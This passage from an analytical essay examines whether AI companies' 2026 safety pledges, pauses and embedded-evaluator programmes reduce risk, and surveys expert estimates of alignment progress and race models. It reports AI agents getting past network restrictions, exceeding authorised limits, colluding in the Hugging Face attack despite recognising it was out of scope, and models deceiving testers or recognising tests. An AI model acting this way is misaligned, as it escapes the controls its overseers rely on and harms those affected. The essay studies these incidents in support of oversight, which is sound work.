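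Anthropic had loosened its terms and, according to the index's reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds.

- OpenAI's April 2025 framework said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It still required safeguards during development for models at its highest, "Critical", level.
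- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted them.
- Meta's framework, as METR recorded it in December 2025, said "we will stop development" of a model with a critical risk that the company could not mitigate. The reviewers counted Meta among the companies that had since retreated.

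### Calls to slow down in 2026

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he called for a "slower pace" in developing advanced models, after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced concerns about existential threats. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, while the other two depended on rivals and governments.

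Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

On 29 September, executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and signalled no government regulation for now.

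The companies' actions in these months were a mixture of restraint and business as usual:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks |
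| 3 September | OpenAI | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Wall Street Journal |

Companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, to train agents. Pausing it delays new products, and shelving a flagship model sacrifices revenue and perhaps customers. These actions are much better evidence of concern than an essay or a social media post, and they are hard to explain as mere publicity. However, both companies were under intense pressure after the July incidents and might have lost more by carrying on.

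The August pauses came before Amodei's essay, so they can't have been a response to it. No pledge required Anthropic to pause, because it had dropped its own commitment six months earlier. OpenAI's framework may have contributed to the pause in internal work, because it requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had just said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity.

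OpenAI's September pause also followed a specific failure. The company attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had authorised. All this looks more like companies stopping to deal with particular faults than deciding to develop AI more slowly.

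Neither company had announced a lasting reduction in pace, and short pauses can easily coexist with faster progress. Suppose a company stops work for two weeks, then makes 20% more progress each week than before because AI does more of the research. It will be back on its original schedule after t weeks, where

1.2t = t + 2

so t = 10. After ten weeks it will be ahead of where it would have been without either the pause or the speed-up. The 20% is invented, but the concern behind the example isn't. METR's November assessment of Anthropic looked at how far AI was speeding up the company's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the speed-up as significant and says that the findings prompted calls for regulation.

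The end of a pause also needs tracing. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That condition is sensible, but it sets no threshold that outsiders could check, so OpenAI alone decides when it has been met.

### The promised evaluators

The commitment on evaluators is the easiest part of the September exchange to trace. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

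The first negotiations fell short of this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. They worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

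A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The terms are fairly close to the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

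The promise of no editorial control doesn't yet cover every evaluator. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review.

Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, raises a different problem because it has other business with Anthropic. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and by that standard Accenture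 shouldn't qualify.

The first major test of METR's terms came on 5 November. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

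This is a reasonable compromise if the alternative is no outside access. A reader can learn what METR concluded and how much of the support is missing. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert can't check whether METR chose the right one, so readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR has less reason to be lenient, but it falls short of the independent verification that Navaie looked for in alignment papers.

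OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with OpenAI choosing which staff they can freely talk to |
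| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training | Primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

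The assessors will see things that outsiders rarely see, including source code, training data and unreleased models. Apollo's terms say that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

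This falls short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms, though its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

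OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which asked only for an independent auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly meets that commitment, but he points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. A company that has made two overlapping pledges can meet the weaker one and leave the stronger one unmentioned. More than two months after Altman made his promise, OpenAI had not kept it, though it could still do so in a later phase.

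None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though Mowshowitz considers this the main job of an embedded evaluator. In October, OpenAI had fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, some staff may now be reluctant to tell an assessor something awkward, and formal access to employees is less useful if they are afraid to talk.

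Lawsuits may eventually reveal more than a voluntary programme does, because they can force a company to hand over documents that an evaluator could only request. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", an allegation OpenAI can contest.

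### From a kept promise to lower risk

Tracing a pledge can show that a team got less computing power than its company promised, that a model came out late, or that an assessor lacks the access it was supposed to have. Working out whether anyone is safer as a result requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

Whether a training pause reduced risk depends on what the company did with the time. If engineers found and fixed the fault that let an agent past its restrictions, the risk from that fault fell, but if they waited two weeks and restarted the same run, the pause only delayed the risk. An evaluator could compare the system before and after the pause, using tests the engineers had not seen. Finding out whether a rival used those two weeks to catch up and released something less safe would be harder. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally depends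 on that possibility, which the record of one company's promises can't settle.

METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside evaluators spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own agents. They found new vulnerabilities in both systems. Fixing these should help, but the number found doesn't show how many remain or how likely a model is to exploit them.

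More access also gives investigators more material than they can read. In the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Apollo's assessment of OpenAI may come closest to connecting a promise with the risk itself. Apollo will examine four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use and that their reasoning would show it if they did. The first claim depends on the second, because if a model can work against its developers without revealing it in its reasoning, Apollo might find no attempts even if there were some.

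## Expert estimates of how far alignment has come

Experts can weigh test scores, incidents and failed experiments together, while no single indicator combines all three. Some have used this evidence to judge how far the whole field of alignment has come. How informative their estimates are depends on the question and on whether anyone could check the answer.

| Question | What could check the answer |
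|---|---|
| How well do today's models behave? | Tests, monitoring and incidents |
| How much of the work on alignment is done? | The total amount of work, which nobody knows in advance |
| When will researchers solve alignment? | An agreed test for a solution, which does not exist |
| Will AI cause a disaster of a stated size by a stated date? | The event itself |

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew their forecasts for human-level AI on a whiteboard. Few of them had ever estimated when alignment would be solved, and those who gave an estimate settled on about 2037. The organisers turned this into a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 years, compared it with a public forecast for AI, and got a 59% chance that alignment would come first.

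A reader objected that this treats the two dates as independent, though they probably affect each other. The result also depends heavily on the forecast for AI. With the same distribution, alignment has a 69% chance of coming first if human-level AI arrives in 2042, but only 31% if it arrives in 2032.

### The estimate of 10% to 20%

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, tries to work out how much of the work of alignment is done. It starts from a scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from trivial through steam engines, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science) to impossible. The author had AI models estimate how much work has gone into each of the middle three and into AI safety.

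| Project | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | About 55 years |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

The range for AI safety is so wide because the models disagreed. One estimate from ChatGPT was 3,500 to 7,900 person-years, and another was 12,000 to 26,000. The author combined the lowest and highest figures, added some research on how models learn, and took the geometric mean:

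√(3,600 × 27,000) ≈ 10,000 person-years

After 10,000 person-years, steam-engine safety was between a third and two thirds complete, while rocketry was about 0.3% complete. The author thinks alignment is between the two, which could mean anywhere from about 0.3% to 67% complete.

The 10% estimate comes from the author's review of recent alignment research, and the essay calls it a gut feeling. The 20% estimate leaves out detailed, less conceptual work, comparable to inspecting boilers. If 10,000 person-years is 10% of the job, the whole job would take 100,000, which is more than steam-engine safety took and far less than Apollo. This matches the author's view of the difficulty but isn't independent evidence for it.

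The next step is a forecast. The author assumes that the field grows by 20% a year, so the total work ever done grows by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, in five years. Alignment would then go from 10% done to 25%, or from 20% to 50%. If growth rose to 50% a year from now on, the factor would be

1 + (ln 1.2 / ln 1.5) × (1.5⁵ − 1) ≈ 4

which gives 40% or 80%. Either way the work would be unfinished in five years, when the author would like it to be done.

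If the field has grown steadily by 20% a year, the estimate of 10,000 total person-years implies about 1,800 in the current year. That is three times the roughly 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count, though the essay deliberately uses a broader definition. The low estimate of 3,600 implies about 660, which is much closer to that count.

One reader objected that a person-year achieves more now than in the 1800s, because researchers have better tools and share results faster, and that a few top people make a disproportionate share of the advances. The author replied that the 10% is based overwhelmingly on progress in the last five or so years, which already reflects these advantages. That is a fair defence of the 10%, but it makes the historical comparison less relevant. If one modern person-year is worth three Victorian ones, alignment has already used as much effort as all of steam-engine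 safety.

The P versus NP problem shows why estimates in person-years can't reliably measure how close a problem is to being solved. It has taken less work than the middle estimate for AI safety, and nobody knows how close a proof is. If alignment also depends on an idea that nobody has had, more staff may not bring a solution much closer. The author doubts that it does, because safety in most fields comes from adding layers of precautions and fixing weaknesses.

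In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment can never be finished because human values conflict and keep changing, partly under the influence of AI. He also cites proofs that no general procedure can verify alignment in every situation. These proofs concern worst cases, as he acknowledges, and don't rule out making failures very rare. But measuring progress as a percentage requires an endpoint, and the essay gives no figure for how small the remaining risk would have to be.

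### Better alignment and higher stakes

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who teaches a course on AI safety, published his account on Windows on Theory in March 2026. He calls his four graphs "fake" because they illustrate his intuitions, and he gives no percentage. He thinks models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, including in how well they follow written specifications for their behaviour. But he considers the improvement too small for the higher stakes that greater capability brings. Dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to deliberate attacks remain unsolved.

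Barak wants ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what users intend. He expects finding them to take many rounds of experiments, not one clever idea. He also doesn't think models are aligned well enough yet to take over the research. He says that AI can help, but that companies will keep using it for riskier work in the meantime.

Barak's best news is that alignment has kept improving even though models have arguably passed the point where people can reliably supervise them. He links this to the lack of significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. The Hugging Face attack happened less than four months later. The agents involved cooperated, which makes it harder to assume that models won't collude, although these agents weren't monitors covering up for each other. Barak had listed systems with many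 agents as a gap in alignment research, so his overall judgement has held up better than the part about collusion.

His account is hard to test further because the graphs don't define a common unit for alignment and stakes. Two people could agree that the gap is growing but disagree about how large it is.

### Hubinger and Leike

Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he thanks his colleague Jan Leike for comments. Leike published the more hopeful *Alignment is not solved* about two months later. The two agree on many of the facts but draw different conclusions.

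| Shared observation | Leike's inference | Hubinger's inference |
|---|---|---|
| Current models are fairly well aligned | Developers can manage misalignment as they scale up reinforcement learning | The most dangerous kind of reinforcement learning has hardly begun |
| People can still understand what models do | They will also be able to check an AI researcher of human ability | The hard part of oversight is still to come |
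| Developers have found and reduced several kinds of misbehaviour | Simple fixes work very well | These were the easy cases, because the models hid their aims badly |

Leike had been more worried in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in tests, o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. He wrote an internal memo about his concerns, which he says "didn't age well". Between May and November, each new generation of Claude did better in Anthropic's automated audits, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too.

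He doesn't think test recognition explains much of this. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Opus 4.5 much better at recognising tests, and removed the data. The final model recognised tests less often and behaved better.

Hubinger accepts that there has been progress, but asks which dangers it addresses. In early 2024 he had described three ways in which training could produce a model with bad aims, and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic:

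- Training on text could produce a misaligned model by itself (5–10%). He has since lowered this to 1–5%.
- Reinforcement learning could accidentally favour a misaligned persona, or character, that the model has learned to play (10–15%). Developers have seen this, but only in forms that were easy to detect.
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, could reward models for gaining power and resources (20–25%). This still worries him most, and he thinks it has barely been tested.

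If the three dangers are independent, his original figures give a 32–43% chance of at least one catastrophe. The best news concerns the first danger, which he had always considered the least likely, so lowering its probability to 1–5% reduces the total only to 29–39%.

He also expects misaligned personas to become harder to detect. A weak model can try to act like a superintelligent schemer, but it does so badly, and training discourages the behavior. A stronger model could do it well enough for training to reward it.

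Leike and Hubinger disagree mainly about whether the growth of reinforcement learning so far was a real test of alignment. Leike had feared that it would produce deceptive agents with goals of their own, and he is encouraged that developers could manage the problems that appeared. Hubinger thinks models have had too little training on long tasks for that danger to appear. I find his argument more convincing on this point, because success with short tasks is weak evidence about a problem that is supposed to come from long ones. One reader of his essay replied that we have learned something about the hard part of alignment, since very capable models have turned out not to be ruthless optimisers.

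Leike and Hubinger also differ on how much alignment research AI can do. Leike hopes to hand the hardest research to a trustworthy AI. Hubinger calls this "a very good plan", but says that the AI researcher itself has to be aligned, which may require solving some of the hard problems first. There may also be too little time to leave everything to the end. A reader of Leike's post added that all research involves vague judgements, even about what to plot and which results look interesting, so people can't check them separately.

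Hubinger is confident that developers can deal with misbehaviour that is easy to detect. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes that they can do even this unless governments and companies take the risk of extinction more seriously. The Hugging Face attack gives that objection some support. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The agent's own words showed the misbehaviour, yet OpenAI did not stop the attack in time.

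In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This is compatible with his view that current models are fairly well aligned, because the estimate mostly concerns systems that don't exist yet. Leike was already optimistic in 2023, when he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his approach was "pretty likely going to work". Some of their disagreement probably comes from what each believed before the recent evidence arrived.

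### A complaint from 2023

In a 2023 essay, one writer complained that "nobody's on the ball" on alignment. The writer estimated that the field had about 300 researchers, against perhaps 100,000 in machine learning, and said that OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven people. The writer thought most research was either too abstract to help with real models or likely to fail on superhuman ones. The leading plan was to improve existing methods and then use AI to help with the rest, which seemed to the writer to amount to improvising and hoping for the best.

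The field has since roughly doubled its technical staff, and much more of its work consists of experiments on real models, such as auditing games. AI already writes almost all the research code on Leike's team. The plan that the writer found unambitious is still largely the plan, though it has become more practical.

The central complaint, that human supervision won't work on models people can't understand, is still valid. But the writer was optimistic, arguing that so little effort had gone into alignment that the lack of progress wasn't evidence that alignment was impossible. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it weakens a little each time a well-funded team makes little progress, as Leike's did in 2025 on tasks without clear right answers.

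### What the AI Impacts surveys ask

Individual experts may have unusual views, so it helps to ask a larger group. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It has asked about the priority of safety research, when advanced AI will arrive, the chance of disaster, and how hard alignment is compared with other problems in AI. None of these questions covers how much of the alignment work is done.

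More than 70% of respondents in the 2023 edition thought safety research deserved greater priority, up from 49% in 2016, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. People answer this question relative to the current level of research, so the share can rise while safety research grows, if their idea of what is needed grows faster. The share measures concern and can't be used to judge whether the research works.

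AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth edition of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that the team invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. The team received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them.

Respondents gave a mean probability of 18.3% that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Some very high answers raised the mean.

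The rise in the median doesn't show that alignment research went badly. Respondents expected advanced AI sooner, in 2042 instead of 2047, so someone pleased with the research could still worry that researchers had less time left. The answers also predate most of the models whose alignment scores have improved.

### How wording changes the answer

Survey respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they answered 2098. The two achievements seem similar, yet the answers are 56 years apart, and the survey team isn't sure why. A question about how much of alignment is solved would be at least as vague.

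Readers can also misunderstand a number even when respondents understood the question. The 18.3% includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so it isn't an estimate of extinction alone. In another project, a report gave 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The organisers later corrected the wording because experts had predicted what share of the panel would say such progress had happened.

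### Who answers

With a response rate of 10%, it matters a lot whether worried people are more likely to reply. Across three versions of the question about disaster, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. Suppose such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. If w is their true share among those invited, then

2w / (1 + w) = 0.51

and w is about 34%. If they were half as likely to reply, it would be about 68%. The survey team also thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues.

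Asking insiders directly creates a different bias. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that the company pays her, which is a reason to suspect bias in the other direction.

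People also choose whether to enter the field. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's 2023 remark that the problem is "ridiculously overblown". Someone who agrees with him is unlikely to spend a career on the problem, and someone who thinks it is hopeless may prefer to campaign for a ban. The essay with the steam engines suggests that Anthropic similarly attracts people with views between these extremes. Agreement among alignment researchers may therefore partly reflect who chose to enter the field.

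The label "expert" is flexible too. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes a panel of 14 "alignment researchers" that includes the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. Both may have good judgement about alignment, but they don't have the same knowledge as someone who trains models.

Larger panels don't remove the problem if members influence one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. On AI that pursues its own goals, the summary reported doubts that current measures were enough, and one expert wrote that "we have no unified theory" of how such goals emerge or how to prevent them. Sharing a summary can correct mistakes and spread useful arguments, but it also means that the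 272 experts' later answers are not independent of one another.

### Estimates without outcomes

We can't tell whether Hubinger, Leike or the average survey respondent is well calibrated about the alignment of superhuman AI. Weather forecasters learn from thousands of forecasts that turn out right or wrong, but nobody has a comparable record on this question. Vague estimates couldn't be scored even once the outcome was known. For example, Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", a warning that includes neither a probability nor a date.

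The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Experts' forecasts implied that a catastrophe caused by AI would be about five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. Researchers could check such a forecast against what happens, but if the catastrophe occurred, the result would come too late to be of much use.

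Smaller predictions can be checked sooner. Researchers could test for the threat Hubinger sees in long tasks by training models to run simulated businesses and looking for hidden power-seeking. He and Leike could each write down beforehand how often they expect it to appear. Leike's memo shows that a specific worry can turn out to be wrong within a year. A good record on such predictions would be a reason to trust someone's judgement about the next few models, but a weaker reason to trust it about systems people can no longer understand.

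## Why concern and results diverge

A company may warn of disaster and have few results to match for several reasons. Outsiders tend to suspect hypocrisy, but rivals may be forcing a sincere company to hurry. Its safety rules may exist mostly for show, or its staff may follow them carefully without making anyone safer. The problem may just be very hard, or the warnings may be about systems that nobody has built yet. Several of these can apply to the same company, but they call for different remedies, so it matters which the evidence supports.

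### Competition

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how teams that fear a disaster can still choose to risk one. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| c | A team's capability | Random, from 0 to μ |
| μ | How much capability matters compared with risk-taking | Above 0 |
| s | The precautions a team takes | 0 (none) to 1 (total safety) |
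| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions (s) slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

Take two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. Suppose one team then cuts its precautions by a small amount, ε. It now also wins the races it would have lost by less than ε, which raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so

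gain from the cut ≈ (ε / μ) × se

But the team would have won half the races anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely to end in disaster by ε:

loss from the cut ≈ ε / 2

Neither team has a reason to change its precautions when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ / (2e)

and a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(2e). If μ is at least 2e, both teams take full precautions.

If μ = 1 and e = 0.8, two teams that start with full precautions each have an incentive to cut them. Either team could gain 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and lose only 0.005 by cutting s by 0.01. Both teams would keep cutting until s = 1/1.6 = 0.625, where the gain and the loss from another such cut are both 0.005. The probability of disaster is then 37.5%.

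Each team's expected payoff at that point is 0.375, compared with 0.6 if both had kept full precautions. Both would therefore support a rule that bound them equally, though neither would take full precautions alone, so a company can sincerely call for regulation while it keeps racing.

More teams make this version of the race more dangerous. With n teams the formula becomes s = μ/(en), so five teams with the same values would face a 75% risk. Information makes it worse too. If each of the two teams knows its own capability but not its rival's, the risk rises from 37.5% to 63%, and if both know everything it is about 59%. In that last case the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead:

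s = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows s = 0.25, and a lead of 0.6 allows s = 0.75.

Several of the model's assumptions fit AI companies poorly. The model's race has one winner and then ends, whereas AI companies sell competing products year after year. *Racing to the Precipice* also treats precautions purely as a disadvantage in the race. One participant in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. In the repeated race of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers may abandon a product after finding out that its developer ignored safety, which gives developers less reason to ignore it.

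Capabilities aren't independent either, because companies that are behind learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If the leaders slowed down, their followers would have less to copy, so cautious leaders might lose less of their lead than the race model implies.

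The most important assumption here is that any team can achieve total safety (s = 1) if it accepts a lower score. No AI company knows how to achieve that level of safety for a system much more capable than people.

A newer model, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), is more realistic in some ways, as it lets a disaster start at any company, not only the winner. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on the share of computing power used for capabilities research, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. If only one company slows down, the effect is much smaller, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan concludes that the September accord at the White House,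 which sets no limit on speed, would leave the race as fast as before.

These figures illustrate a scenario and aren't estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition in his model so that companies would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore assumes that competition is the problem and can't be used to test whether it is, but it can be used to explore how much a common rule might help if the assumption is correct.

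Evidence from behaviour is more useful for that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Participants in a simplified game have far less at stake than AI company executives, but AI company staff describe similar pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The revised pledges to pause, some of which now depend on what rivals do, also fit this explanation.

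Competition can't easily explain why rival companies behave so differently. On the Future of Life Institute's list, Anthropic has dozens of safety papers and xAI has none. Competition also doesn't explain why well-supported researchers stop making progress. It would be a much less convincing explanation if a binding rule slowed every company and they spent the extra time on products, or if a company with a long, secure lead took no more care than the others.

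### Cheap talk

Some companies may warn of danger because a warning makes their product sound powerful, appeals to idealistic recruits and may win the goodwill of regulators. If an insincere company would say the same things as a sincere one, listeners can learn almost nothing about a company's sincerity from its warnings.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones say they take catastrophic risks seriously, hearing the company say so raises the probability that it is sincere from 50% to only 51%. If 40% of sincere companies but only 5% of insincere ones would postpone a valuable product, seeing the company postpone one raises that probability from 50% to 89%.

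The difference comes from cost. As Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* explains, people who care less about an issue are less willing to pay for a signal, so paying for it can reveal who cares. Let C be what a safety measure costs a company, R what the company gains if others believe it is concerned, and B the value that only a sincere company places on the reduction in risk. An insincere company acts only if R is greater than C, while a sincere one acts if R + B is greater than C. The measure distinguishes them when

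R < C < R + B

If R is $100 million and B is $250 million, both kinds of company would accept a delay that cost $60 million, only the sincere kind would accept one that cost $300 million, and neither would accept one that cost $400 million. So a company that refuses a very expensive measure may still be sincere, particularly if it expects a rival to take its place and cancel most of the benefit.

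In a brief on AI, the Georgetown research centre CSET describes four ways to make a signal costly:

- A public promise ties the sender's hands if breaking it would damage the sender's reputation or political standing.
- Sunk costs are payments built in from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due later, for example when a company agrees to continuing checks on how it uses its chips.
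- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender may recover them over time. CSET's examples include investment in models that are easier to interpret.

Models that follow instructions better also sell better, so a company that is insincere about its concern for AI alignment still has a commercial reason to fund some alignment research.

Typical company statements and actions can be put in rough order of what they would cost a company that didn't care:

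| Statement or action | Cost to an insincere company |
|---|---|
| Saying that AI could cause a catastrophe | Close to nothing, and possibly a benefit |
| Promising to "commit generally" to safety research, as in the White House text that Wang and colleagues scored | Close to nothing, because nobody could prove a breach |
| Calling for regulation | Little, unless a law passes that burdens the company more than its rivals |
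| Promising a fixed amount by a fixed date | Loss of reputation, if outsiders can check |
| Describing a safety measure in a share prospectus | Legal liability, if the description is false |
| Letting outside evaluators publish what they find | Loss of control over bad news |
| Withholding a finished model | Lost revenue and perhaps lost customers |

It can be hard to place an announcement in this order, and Anthropic's latest delay is an example. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

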